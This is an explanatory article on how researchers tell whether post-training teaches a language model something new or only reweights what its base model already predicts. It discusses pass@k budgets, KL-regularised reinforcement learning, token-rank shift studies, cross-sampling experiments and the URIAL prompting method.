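# Telling new learning in a language model from what its base model already predicts

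## What it means for the base model to predict a behaviour already

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Developers usually train one in two stages, first on a very large body of writing, which produces the base model, and then on much less data, so that it answers questions, follows instructions, turns down some requests or solves problems. The second stage changes how the model behaves, sometimes drastically, but it is hard to tell whether it added a skill or value the model lacked or made the model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. The difference matters in practice because, if the base model could already produce the behaviour, anyone who has that model may be able to get the same behaviour from it without the later training.

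### From next-token prediction to post-training

A language model predicts text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Given some text, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. After "The capital of France is", a competent model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and divide the remaining 0.1 among all the other tokens. To write an answer, a program draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. During training, an optimiser slightly adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that came next in the training text.

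A base model has been trained only to predict the next token in text, so it continues whatever text it is given. If that text is an exam question, the model may answer it or may write the next exam question.

Post-training covers all changes that developers make to the parameters after pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same arithmetic as pretraining but trains the model to reproduce example answers. In preference training, people or another model pick the better of two answers, and training raises the probability of answers like the winners. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives the model no answers to copy. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop, in which the model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks the results or runs tests, and the update depends on how the answers scored relative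 to each other. This kind of RLVR can therefore reward only text that the model has produced, whereas SFT can train it on text it would never have written.

### Four things that "already" can mean

Someone who holds that the base model "already" predicted a behaviour may mean any of the following.

- The behaviour is the base model's first choice. At each step, the token that the trained model picked also stands at the top of the base model's list (its position there is its base rank).
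- The behaviour turns up among many samples. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct.
- The behaviour turns up after a suitable prompt, with no change to the parameters.
- The behaviour turns up after very little further training.

These can disagree, and by a wide margin. Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, ran eight base models on three benchmarks in which a model has to call software tools over several turns. They varied the number of tries, and they ran the models with and without a "harness", which consists of a simple system prompt and a more lenient reader of the model's tool calls. The average success rates, in per cent, were these:

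| Benchmark | One try | 32 tries | One try, harness | 32 tries, harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 5.59 | 15.19 | 15.63 | 49.13 |
| WebShop | 6.32 | 39.48 | 9.73 | 49.15 |
| ACEBench | 44.24 | 89.25 | 42.63 | 87.69 |

A researcher who gives base models one try at each BFCL task, without the harness, will conclude that they can hardly use tools, but with the harness and 32 tries they solve half the tasks. The effect of the harness varies by benchmark: it helps about as much as 31 extra tries on BFCL, helps far less on WebShop, and slightly hurts performance on ACEBench. Some of the BFCL gain may also come from the lenient parser, which can accept a correct call that the benchmark's own parser would reject. In that case, the model produced the behaviour on the first try and the measurement missed it.

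Two models with the same score can improve by very different amounts with further training. Mao and colleagues compared two checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo, a language model. Both answered 3.5% of a set of synthetic arithmetic problems correctly. After the same RLVR, the best run from one checkpoint reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%. These are best runs rather than averages, so the typical gap is smaller. Mao and colleagues define a checkpoint's reachability as the highest expected performance that a stated family of training procedures can attain from it within a stated training budget.

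### Elicitation, creation and the need for a budget

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can produce in practice, under finite budgets for sampling, search and optimisation. They call post-training capability elicitation if it only makes behaviours in this set more reliable, and capability creation if it changes the set so that the model can produce behaviours it previously could not. These definitions don't depend on the training method, so SFT on solutions from a stronger model may create a capability, and reinforcement learning may only elicit one.

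The words "in practice" carry most of the load. In mathematics, the support of a distribution is the set of outcomes with a probability above zero, and for language models that notion is useless. A softmax never outputs an exact zero. Every token has some probability at every step, and so does every finite string of tokens, including a correct proof of any provable theorem. The same holds for a network with random parameters that has never seen a word of text. By the strict criterion nothing could ever count as new. (Some sampling programs do cut off the least likely tokens, but then the zeros come from the program's settings.)

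Deciding whether a base model already predicts a behaviour therefore requires a probability threshold, and *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) shows how the number of samples sets one. If a single answer is correct with probability s, then n independent answers include at least one correct one with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. If s is one in a thousand, ten tries will find a correct answer about 1% of the time, and a thousand tries about 63% of the time. After 8,192 wrong answers in a row, a researcher can say with 95% confidence only that s is below about one in 2,700, not that it is zero.

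One of their comparisons shows the verdict turning with the budget. The trained model, ProRL, solved 96% of a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles on the first try, and the model from which its training started solved 12%. With 2,048 tries per puzzle both solved all of them. At a budget of one, training seems to have created a skill; at 2,048 it made an existing one some eight times more dependable. (The starting model here was not a pure base model, since it had already learned from the reasoning of a larger one. The comparison therefore isolates what the reinforcement learning added.)

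A sampling budget can also be too large. With enough tries, a model will hit the right answer to a multiple-choice question by luck, and Qu (2026) warns in *Primitives and Paths* that high budgets inflate scores this way wherever the set of possible answers is small. The choice of test questions matters as much as the number of tries. In one of Qu's experiments, a small Gemma model solved none of 150 test problems in 64 tries each, yet reinforcement learning raised its first-try success rate to 48%. The training logs showed that, before the training, the model had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once, which was evidently enough for learning to start. Qu concludes that whether reinforcement learning creates capabilities can be answered only for a given base model in a given state.

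*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical account of this in terms of coverage, which is roughly how much probability a pretrained model puts on good answers, relative to a number of attempts N. It proves that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for drawing N answers and keeping the best one to succeed. Average skill at next-token prediction is a poorer guide to that success. In the paper's graph-reasoning experiment, the model's fit to the data distribution kept improving during training while its coverage at times got worse. A base model can therefore get better at predicting text overall while becoming less likely to produce a particular rare, good answer.

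### Training as reweighting

Much post-training by reinforcement learning includes a penalty for drifting away from the base model. Write x for the prompt, y for an answer, p₀ for the base model's probabilities, q for the trained model's and R for the reward. Training then looks for the q that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[R(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0)$$

The first term is the average reward. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far q has moved from p₀, and the number β sets the price of moving. The problem has an exact solution:

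$$q^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,p_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The formula multiplies each answer's base probability by a factor that grows with its reward, and Z rescales the results so that they add up to one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this as a Bayesian update in which the base model is the prior belief and the reward is the evidence.

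In a small example from Wu and colleagues, a base model answers wrongly with probability 0.9 and correctly with probability 0.1. Correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and β is set so that a correct answer's probability is multiplied by a factor of 9 before rescaling. This gives 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, which equals the weight of the wrong answer, so after rescaling each has a probability of one half. If there are several correct answers, they all get the same factor, so their relative probabilities do not change. If a correct answer has a base probability of one in a million, the same factor raises it to only about nine in a million, which is still too rare to notice. Raising it to one half takes a factor of about a million, which means a reward of nearly 14 times β.

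This also explains why a smooth process can look like a sudden discovery. A rare answer overtakes a common one once its advantage in reward, divided by β, exceeds the logarithm of the ratio of the common answer's base probability to its own. The rare answer stays in the minority until then and dominates soon after.

Reinforcement learning may still add something to the base model, because the formula describes only the ideal end point, one prompt at a time. Real training works from samples, so an answer that the model never writes earns no reward, however large its factor would have been. An update on one problem also changes the answers to others. Li and Liu show that SFT fits the same formula if one chooses the "reward" to suit the example answers. But almost any change to a model fits it with a suitable choice of reward, so a change can't be classed as elicitation just because it is a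 reweighting. That depends on how large the reweighting is and whether the base model could have produced the answer within the budget.

Li and Liu describe the cases by picturing the base model's probabilities as a landscape. Behaviours in basins, such as a familiar format or tone, appear steadily under ordinary sampling. Behaviours in tails are rare on the first try but appear among many samples, and reweighting can make them common, often with large gains on benchmarks. Behaviours behind barriers require a run of unlikely intermediate steps. If a task has ten steps and the model gets each right one time in a hundred, the probability of a complete success is one in 10²⁰, too low for any realistic amount of sampling to find one. But if a checker can confirm each step and a search program keeps the confirmed ones, the task takes about a hundred tries per step, or a thousand in total.

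Li and Liu count crossing a barrier as creation, because something besides reweighting has changed how the model arrives at its answers. They add an unsupported regime, in which the base model gives the behaviour no probability and only new information or a different learning process can help. For a softmax model, this regime exists only as a limit. In the barrier case, what counts as creation depends on the base model's budget. The ten-step task was already within reach if that budget includes the search program, but otherwise training with search counts as creation. Li and Liu concede that accessible support has no single correct estimator. Anyone claiming creation therefore has to specify the budget, including search and tools.

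### The superficial alignment hypothesis and its first trouble

The best-known version of this argument is *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, May 2023). The researchers fine-tuned a LLaMA base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts and answers, without preference training or reinforcement learning. Three quarters of the examples came from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. Human raters compared answers to 300 test prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, in 65%. Adding 30 example dialogues to the training data raised the share of excellent replies in conversation from 45.2% to 76.1%, though the test included only ten conversations.

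Zhou and colleagues drew from this the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which format to use with users. They relied on the last of the four meanings of "already", inferring that the ability must have been there because so little training could hardly have taught so much. That inference is persuasive for conversation but less so for values. The training set held 13 prompts with some toxic or malicious content, each with a full or partial refusal, and the finished model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts. Without the base model's own score on those prompts, we cannot tell how much the 13 examples contributed.

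In the same month, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested whether small open models could catch up with ChatGPT by training on its answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the imitators' answers equal to ChatGPT's or better. But a gap remained on benchmarks. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter base model scored 20, the same model scored 15 after broad imitation training, and ChatGPT scored 31. The imitators did pick up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained imitator 81%, close to ChatGPT's 83% agreement with itself.

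The fall from 20 to 15 need not mean that the model forgot anything, because the benchmark requires short, exact answers and the training data consisted of chat. The lack of any rise is the stronger finding. Training on about 6,000 synthetic questions in the style of the benchmark did raise the score, to 27, but the examples may have taught either new facts or only the habit of stating known ones briefly. Gudibande and colleagues lean towards the second explanation and agree with LIMA that pretraining is the main source of ability. Yet their study weakens LIMA's main evidence, which also came from human raters comparing models' answers. If raters mistake style for substance, good ratings after training on 1,000 examples show mostly that a model can learn style from few examples.

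Later work questioned the hypothesis itself. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that the early studies only showed superficial methods can align a model to some degree, and did not measure how much of alignment is superficial. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) finds the terms "knowledge" and "capabilities" too vague for the hypothesis to be tested. Supporters of the hypothesis had meant at least three different things by "superficial" (few examples, few changed parameters, or a prompt alone). The paper proposes replacing these with a measure of task complexity.

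### New to the world and new to the model

An output can be new to the world even if the base model already had the ability to produce it. When an AI system in 2026 proves a theorem that had been open for decades, nobody has written that proof before, but the ability to find it may come from pretraining on mathematical writing, from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, or from the search program around the model. The finished proof will read the same in each case, and a computer check can establish that the theorem is true but not where the ability to prove it came from.

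A model can also gain a new competence without producing new output, or the reverse. A model that had no usable grasp of long multiplication before learning it in post-training has gained a new competence, even though any pocket calculator gives the same answers. A base model that rambles for a page will nearly always produce text that nobody has written before, but it needs no new competence to do so.

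Researchers can test whether the proof depended on post-training by running the base model in the same system, with the same proof checker, search program and number of attempts. If the base model also finds a proof, post-training was not necessary for the result with that many attempts. If it fails, it might still find one with a better prompt or a longer search. Outsiders can seldom run this test because the developers of closed systems rarely release their base models.

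## Ranking a trained model's tokens under its base model

When a trained model and its base model are both public, a researcher can take an answer the trained model wrote and measure how readily the base model would have written each token. The test takes little compute because the base model processes each answer only once. Some of the boldest claims that post-training adds little to a model come from this test.

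### From an answer to a list of ranks

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) sets out a four-step procedure that several later studies adopted.

1. Give the trained model a question and let it answer by greedy decoding, which means taking the most probable token at every step.
2. For each position in the answer, give the base model the question and everything the trained model wrote before that position.
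3. Sort the base model's vocabulary by probability and note where the trained model's token stands. This is the token's base rank.
4. Call the position unshifted if the base rank is 1, marginal if it is 2 or 3, and shifted if the token stands below third place.

Suppose a user asks for the smallest breed of dog. The table uses made-up ranks and treats each word as one token.

| Answer so far | Trained model's next token | Base rank | Position |
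|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | Thank | 60 | shifted |
| Thank | you | 1 | unshifted |
| Thank you for | asking | 2 | marginal |
| Thank you for asking! The | smallest | 1 | unshifted |
| Thank you for asking! The smallest breed is the | Chihuahua | 1 | unshifted |

The base model would hardly ever have started the answer with "Thank", but given that word, its predictions closely match the rest of the answer, including the fact the user wanted.

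Lin and colleagues ran the procedure on 1,000 questions. For Llama-2-Chat, which Meta trained from Llama-2 with example answers and human preferences, 77.7% of the tokens were unshifted, and 92.2% stood among the base model's top three. They also compared Llama-2 with Vicuna and Mistral with Mistral-Instruct, two models whose developers had used only SFT. Across the three pairs, 5 to 7% of tokens were shifted. (The project page, *Alignment as Token Distribution Shifts* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023), gives 5 to 8%, which fits the Llama-2 average better.)

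The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "Hello", "Thank", "However", "Here" and the "Remember" that opens a closing reminder. In an example about dogs, the word "Chihuahua" and the breed's weight and length were all at unshifted positions. Shifts also became rarer later in the answer. The average base rank fell below 5 soon after the fifth token, and the base model's probability for the trained model's token was close to 1 towards the end.

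Lin and colleagues took this as direct evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis, and supported the hypothesis further with a separate test in which a prompt with three examples brought base models close to their trained versions. But the list of "stylistic" tokens also contains "cannot", "sorry" and the first part of "apologise". If someone asks for help with a burglary, the opening words, such as "I cannot" or "Sure, here", determine whether the answer refuses or helps. The base model can predict either continuation well once it has the opening, so the refusal counts as only one or two shifted tokens in a hundred. For values, a small share of shifted tokens is therefore very weak evidence of how much the behaviour changed.

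Another explanation for the decline in shifts along the answer is that almost any text gets easier to predict as more of it becomes available, because the earlier part reveals the topic, vocabulary, format and often the answer to the question. Shifts would therefore become rarer even if the trained model had learned something new and put it in its first sentence.

### From ranks to whole distributions

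A token's rank doesn't show how probable it is. A third-ranked token may have a probability of 0.2 or 0.0002, and the base model will write it regularly only in the first case. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot team, therefore compares the two models' whole distributions at each position. It studies models trained by RLVR, whereas the 2023 work studied chat assistants.

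Their measure is the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence. If p is the base model's distribution over the next token and q is the trained model's, then

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q)$$

The formula averages the two distributions and measures how far each lies from the average. The result ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to log 2 (about 0.69), when they have no token in common. The KL divergence has no upper limit, so a few extreme positions could dominate its average.

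The top-ranked token can change when the JS divergence is small and stay the same when it is larger. Suppose a position has only two candidates, "So" and "Wait". If the base model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the trained model gives them 0.4 and 0.6, the top choice changes, but the divergence is only 0.02. If the base model gives them 0.55 and 0.45 and the trained model gives them 0.99 and 0.01, the top choice stays the same, but the divergence is 0.17. A table of ranks would not show that training made a nearly even choice almost certain in the second case.

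Meng and colleagues compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two models that others had trained from it, one with a method called DAPO and one from a project called SimpleRL. DAPO doesn't penalize drifting from the base model and leaves more room to raise the probability of unlikely tokens, while SimpleRL sets tighter limits. On the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition for school students, the base model answered about 8% of problems correctly, SimpleRL about 25% and DAPO about 45%.

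The researchers compared the models on answers that the trained models wrote, and found a divergence near zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. Their method favours near-zero values because, to match their sampling settings, they first cut each distribution down to the most probable tokens that together hold 70% of the probability. If both models give the same token more than 70%, the divergence is exactly zero, even if one gives it 75% and the other 99%. But the changes were still sparse when they repeated the calculation without the cut-off.

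At positions where the divergence exceeded 0.1, the trained model's top-ranked token was usually one that the base model also ranked highly. It was the base model's top-ranked token in about 30% of these cases, and among its top three in over 80% for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's top-ranked tokens at these positions had a base probability below 0.01, and almost none of SimpleRL's did.

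When Meng and colleagues instead used SFT to train the same base model on 42,000 answers from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, the changes were denser, ran through the whole answer and more often promoted tokens from outside the base model's top three. The comparison mixes the effect of the training method with that of the text, since only the SFT model learned from another model's phrasing.

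Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, had already reported a similar contrast, and their numbers show why the size of a shift is a poor measure of what a model gained. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems in two ways, by RLVR and by SFT on answers from a 32-billion-parameter model. The RLVR model's tokens stood on average 0.98 places lower in the base model's list than in its own. For an SFT model trained on answers without long reasoning, the average was 10.6 places. Yet the RLVR model raised the score on AIME 2024 from 13.0% to 55.7%, and this SFT model raised it only to 16.0%. The model that moved about ten times as far gained about a fourteenth as much. (An average rank is also a fragile number. In an answer of 500 tokens, one token at rank 5,000 adds ten places to the average by itself.)

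### Swapping tokens between the two models

Meng and colleagues then asked whether the few changed positions account for the gain in accuracy. They used cross-sampling, in which one model writes the answer and the other supplies a single token whenever the JS divergence exceeds a threshold. The first model then continues from the altered text. They set the threshold between 0.03 and 0.1 for these models. Forward cross-sampling inserts tokens from the model trained by reinforcement learning (the RL model) into the base model's answer, and reverse cross-sampling inserts the base model's tokens into the RL model's answer.

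The table counts only swaps that changed the token. Accuracies are in per cent, averaged over 32 answers per problem.

| Problems | RL model | Direction | Tokens changed per answer | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | forward | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2 | over 25 |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | reverse | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5 | under 8.3 |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | forward | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2 | over 44 |
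| AIME 2024 | DAPO | reverse | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8 | under 8.5 |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | forward | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3 | over 14 |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | reverse | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7 | under 4 |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | forward | 230 (6.5%) | about 5 | over 33 |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | reverse | 181 (9.9%) | 32 | under 4.5 |

Swapping thirteen tokens in an answer was enough to raise the base model's accuracy on AIME 2025 slightly above SimpleRL's. Accuracy rose steadily as the researchers allowed more swaps, so no single token accounted for the gain.

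The reverse results are harder to interpret. Any token that does not fit the preceding reasoning can disrupt a model's output, so a fall in accuracy need not mean that a skill is missing. On AIME 2025, SimpleRL with 31 foreign tokens scored below 4%, less than the base model scored by itself, so at least part of the fall seems to come from disruption.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran a forward test with better controls on Qwen3-4B-Base and a model they trained from it by RLVR. The base model generated the text, except that they used the RL model's top token wherever the two models' top tokens differed. On 120 AIME problems, the base model scored 10.0%, the RL model 19.3% and the mixture 18.4%, with only 4% of the mixture's tokens coming from the RL model. The mixture therefore achieved 90.5% of the RL model's gain, though with 120 problems the 95% interval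 runs from 77% to 109%.

All of the mixture's answers began with "Alright", the RL model's usual opening. Forcing the base model to begin with that word, and changing nothing else, raised its score to 13.2%, about a third of the gain. Zhang and colleagues then kept the opening and, at each later disagreement, had the base model use its own most probable token instead of sampling, which raised the score to 14.7%. The remaining gain, from 14.7% to 18.4%, therefore depends on which tokens the RL model picks at those points rather than on less random sampling.

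*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) also replaced the base model's token wherever the RL model preferred another, and the mixture matched the RL model's accuracy exactly. This match was guaranteed because the experiment used greedy decoding throughout. The mixture always used the RL model's top token, either because both models agreed on it or because it was swapped in, so it had to reproduce the RL model's answer word for word, whatever the RL model had learned. In a more informative control, putting a random alternative from the base model's top 20 at the same positions did no better than the base model, and often did worse.

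### Borrowed prefixes

In the 2023 procedure, the base model predicts each next token from text that the trained model wrote, without having to continue its own output. This makes the base model look more capable than it is, because it may predict each token well but be unable to write the whole response itself.

An answer from Zhang and colleagues' mixture shows the effect. The base model had added 404 and 405 to get 809. The RL model then supplied the token "Wait", and the base model continued with "but we need to ensure that we are not double-counting". A table of ranks would show this check as one shifted token followed by a dozen that the base model predicted easily, but without "Wait" the base model might have reported 809.

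The example also supports the view that RLVR adds little, because the base model evidently could continue the check and perhaps lacks only the habit of starting one. Zhang and colleagues tried to supply that habit with a rule. They inserted "Wait" into the base model's text at places where statistics suggested the RL model might use it, such as a section heading right after a formula. The score dropped from 10.0% to 4.5%. The RL model selected places where a check was worth making, which this rule failed to do, so its behavior was more than a fixed habit of inserting one word. Whether to call that a new skill or better timing of an old one is partly a matter of wording.

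Researchers can avoid testing the base model on prefixes it didn't write by having it generate the answer, then finding the RL model's top choice at each position. Akgül and colleagues did this for four pairs of models on 500 mathematics problems. The two models' top choices differed at roughly 1 to 4% of positions. Where they differed, the RL model's choice ranked, on average, just below second in the base model's list. It fell outside the base model's top five at only 0.01 to 0.12% of positions. Akgül and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning selects among options the base model already has and does not teach it new capabilities.

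Prefixes written by the base model have the opposite limitation, because they include only contexts that the base model reaches. Suppose the RL model solves a geometry problem by introducing coordinates, while the base model always starts with angles. The comparison then covers reasoning about angles and never reaches the steps that follow from coordinates. Each kind of prefix leaves out part of the difference between the models, so a careful study would report results for both.

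### Rare choices multiply

Shares of tokens also hide how quickly small probabilities shrink when a model has to get several of them right. Take an answer of 1,000 tokens in which the base model agrees almost perfectly with the trained model at 950 positions and gives the trained model's token a probability of 0.05 at the other 50. Many of those 50 tokens could well be second or third in the base model's list. By the usual count at least 95% of the answer is unshifted. But the probability that the base model writes it is at most

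$$0.05^{50}\approx 10^{-65}$$

No practical amount of sampling would produce that answer. Even if 38 second-choice tokens each had a probability of 0.3, which is high for a second choice, the chance of sampling all of them would be about one in 10²⁰.

The same arithmetic can also make a common behaviour look rare. Any particular long text is improbable, even 1,000 tokens that a base model writes at an average probability of 0.8, which have a joint probability of around 10⁻⁹⁷. How often the base model shows a behaviour depends on the total probability of all the texts that show it. The 50 unlikely tokens can have the same ranks whether they are word choices, such as "large" instead of "big", or steps that a solution can't do without. The behaviour may be common if they are word choices, because the base model has many other ways to say the same thing, but the base model will almost never produce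 it if all 50 steps are necessary.

Which case applies to the reasoning models is unclear. Zhang and colleagues looked at 38 successful answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times in a row. Of the replacements that changed the text, 75% were ordinary content words, often paraphrases, and only about 3% were "Wait", "Alright" or the beginning of words like "Recheck", which suggests harmless differences in wording. But a word that makes no difference to a reader may still alter what the model writes a hundred tokens later. Meng and colleagues report that the swapped tokens in their experiments were also mostly plausible and often meant the same to a human reader, yet swapping them changed the accuracy.

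A long answer can still contain many tokens that the base model finds very unlikely. DAPO's figures imply answers of roughly 3,600 tokens. If up to 17% of the positions diverge, and in 5% of those the base model gives DAPO's top-ranked token a probability below 0.01, one answer could contain as many as thirty such tokens. The true number is probably lower, since not every position in the 17% passes the threshold of 0.1. But even with ten, the base model's probability of producing all of them is below 1 in 10²⁰. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that these rare promotions may matter for reasoning and that the stronger model makes more of them.

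### How much agreement to expect anyway

An agreement of 77.7% means little without something to compare it with, because much of any text is predictable. For example, nearly every writer of English puts "hand" after "on the other", whatever they know about the subject.

The most useful comparison would be to rank, under the base model, the tokens of answers written by human experts or by a model that clearly knows more than the base model. If around 75% of those tokens were also unshifted, the figure for Llama-2-Chat would reflect English prose and hardly anything about training. This exact comparison isn't available, but three results come close.

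*Infini-gram* (2024) describes a program that predicts text without learning in the usual sense. The program searches a large body of text for the longest match with the words so far and predicts whatever came next there. The paper reports that these predictions agree with human-written text on 47% of tokens, even though the program has no grasp of what the writer was trying to say. This figure isn't directly comparable with 77.7%, because a greedy model always takes the most likely word, while human writers don't always do so.

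In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), 60 participants made 18,530 guesses at the next token and did worse than every language model in the comparison. The smallest model had 125 million parameters and could not have held a sensible conversation. Predicting the next token is evidently a different ability from understanding the subject, so high agreement on next tokens is weak evidence of understanding.

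*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (Shen, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compares a small base model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, with a stronger reasoning model of 8 billion parameters. The large model is not a trained version of the small one, and nobody would expect a model thirteen times smaller to contain all of its abilities. If disagreement on only a few tokens meant that nothing new had been added, these two models should disagree on nearly every token.

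They don't. On text by the small model, about 8% of the tokens accounted for the marked disagreement. When the large model took over for single tokens at such points, the effect was striking. The table gives the average pass@8 over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Who writes the answer | Pass@8 (%) |
|---|---|
| Small base model alone | 36.0 |
| Small base model, large model writes about 4% of tokens at points of disagreement | 61.4 |
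| Small base model, large model writes about 13% at points of disagreement | 80.0 |
| Small base model, large model writes a random 25% | 55.2 |
| Small model after reasoning training | 64.1 |
| Large reasoning model alone | 87.3 |

The small base model solved none of the 2025 AIME problems in eight tries, but it solved 56.7% when the large model supplied 13% of its tokens.

Meng and colleagues found the same pattern for RLVR, in which two models agree almost everywhere and a few borrowed tokens recover most of the difference in skill. Here the tokens come from a model with plainly more knowledge, so the pattern cannot by itself show that a trained model only does what its base model could already do. The comparison is limited because both models belong to the Qwen3 family and may have been trained on similar text, and because Shen and colleagues measured disagreement by cross-entropy rather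 than by base rank or JS divergence. In a second pair, from the Llama family, the guide had to write about 20% of the tokens to recover a similar share of the gap.

### Whether the better answers were accessible all along

Meng and colleagues claim that RLVR steers the base model towards better lines of reasoning that remain accessible to it, not that the base model would write the RL model's answers. Qwen Pilot's summary of *Sparse but Critical* (2026) presents this steering as the main insight of the work. Like any claim about accessible support, this one should state a sampling budget.

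Cross-sampling does show that the base model can carry out these solutions once something else has made the difficult choices. In the forward test with SimpleRL, the base model wrote 96% of each answer, including most of the algebra and arithmetic, and got the right result as often as the RL model. A model that couldn't multiply or rearrange an equation would have failed even with those choices made for it.

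But in this experiment the RL model computes its own prediction at every step, and those predictions decide both where to intervene and what to write. The base model has neither kind of help when it works alone. This help could be substantial even though the RL model supplies few tokens. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which takes ten bits to specify, and 38 choices between just two tokens can carry 38 bits. A few tokens can therefore carry a lot of guidance, though nobody suggests that the RL model encodes the answer in them. The experiment with the 8-billion-parameter guide suggests that models can use such guidance well.

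A mixture can do something that neither of its parts does. When Zhang and colleagues allowed 256 tries per problem, their mixture solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, while the RL model solved 61.4% and the base model 61.6%, though the mixture's lead over the base model could be due to chance. They say that such results do not show that reinforcement learning creates lines of reasoning the base model lacks, because the mixture is a third way of generating text. For the same reason, the mixture's successes can't show that the base model could have produced those lines of reasoning on its own.

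Akgül and colleagues give better support for Meng and colleagues' claim, because their base model gets no tokens from outside. They collected 20 of the base model's answers to each of 50 problems that it solved only some of the time. They then trained a small add-on to favour, at positions where the model was uncertain, the choices that had led to correct answers. With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the score on the set of 500 mathematics problems from 58.6% to 70.6%. Two models trained by full reinforcement learning scored 65.6% and 73.2%. Since every training answer came from the base model, much of the usual gain on problems of this difficulty seems to require only text that the base model would write.

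Zhang and colleagues' count at 256 tries points the same way for harder problems. With 16 tries, the base model solved 31% of the problems and the RL model solved 39%, but by 256 tries the base model had caught up. The two models may not have solved the same problems, and a right answer to a competition problem can come from faulty reasoning. Still, the result is evidence about what the base model does when it has to write every token itself, which ranking the RL model's tokens cannot provide.

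## Prompting and repeatedly sampling the base model

In two tests, the base model writes the whole answer itself with its parameters unchanged. Researchers improve the prompt in one test, and in the other they sample many answers and check whether any is right.

### Turning a base model into an assistant with a prompt

A base model given only a question may repeat it, write more questions or drift into background information. Lin and colleagues tried to prevent this by using the same prompt for every question, which they called URIAL (Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment). It begins with a system prompt, adapted from the one for Llama-2-Chat, that describes a helpful, polite, honest and harmless assistant that can refuse to answer. Three questions with sample answers follow. One asks for common types of renewable energy, one asks how a detective can get a confession without violating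 a suspect's rights, and one asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The sample answers engage with the question in a friendly tone, list points where appropriate and end with a summary. The third answer also explains what is wrong with torturing the friend and suggests alternatives. The whole prompt is 1,011 tokens long.

GPT-4 scored the models' answers to 800 ordinary questions for five qualities on a scale from 1 to 5, and ChatGPT scored their answers to 200 malicious or provocative requests for safety. The table gives two of the six scores and the average of all six.

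| Model | Method | Factuality | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | bare template | 3.14 | 1.57 | 2.90 |
| Llama-2-7B | three plain examples | 3.56 | 1.97 | 3.18 |
| Llama-2-7B | three retrieved examples | 4.00 | 2.17 | 3.72 |
| Llama-2-7B | URIAL | 4.16 | 4.29 | 4.33 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | post-training | 4.26 | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | URIAL | 4.50 | 4.92 | 4.63 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | post-training | 4.29 | 4.75 | 4.44 |
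| Llama-2-70B | bare template | 3.78 | 1.50 | 3.33 |
| Llama-2-70B | URIAL | 4.65 | 4.96 | 4.74 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | post-training | 4.54 | 5.00 | 4.67 |

With URIAL, the smaller Llama model came close to its chat version, and the other two base models scored slightly higher than their chat versions. A different set of three examples gave Mistral an average of 4.64 instead of 4.63, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky choice of examples. Post-training seems to have made the model worse in at least one case. When asked whether Facebook had changed its corporate name, Mistral-7B-Instruct answered no, while the base model with URIAL gave the new name.

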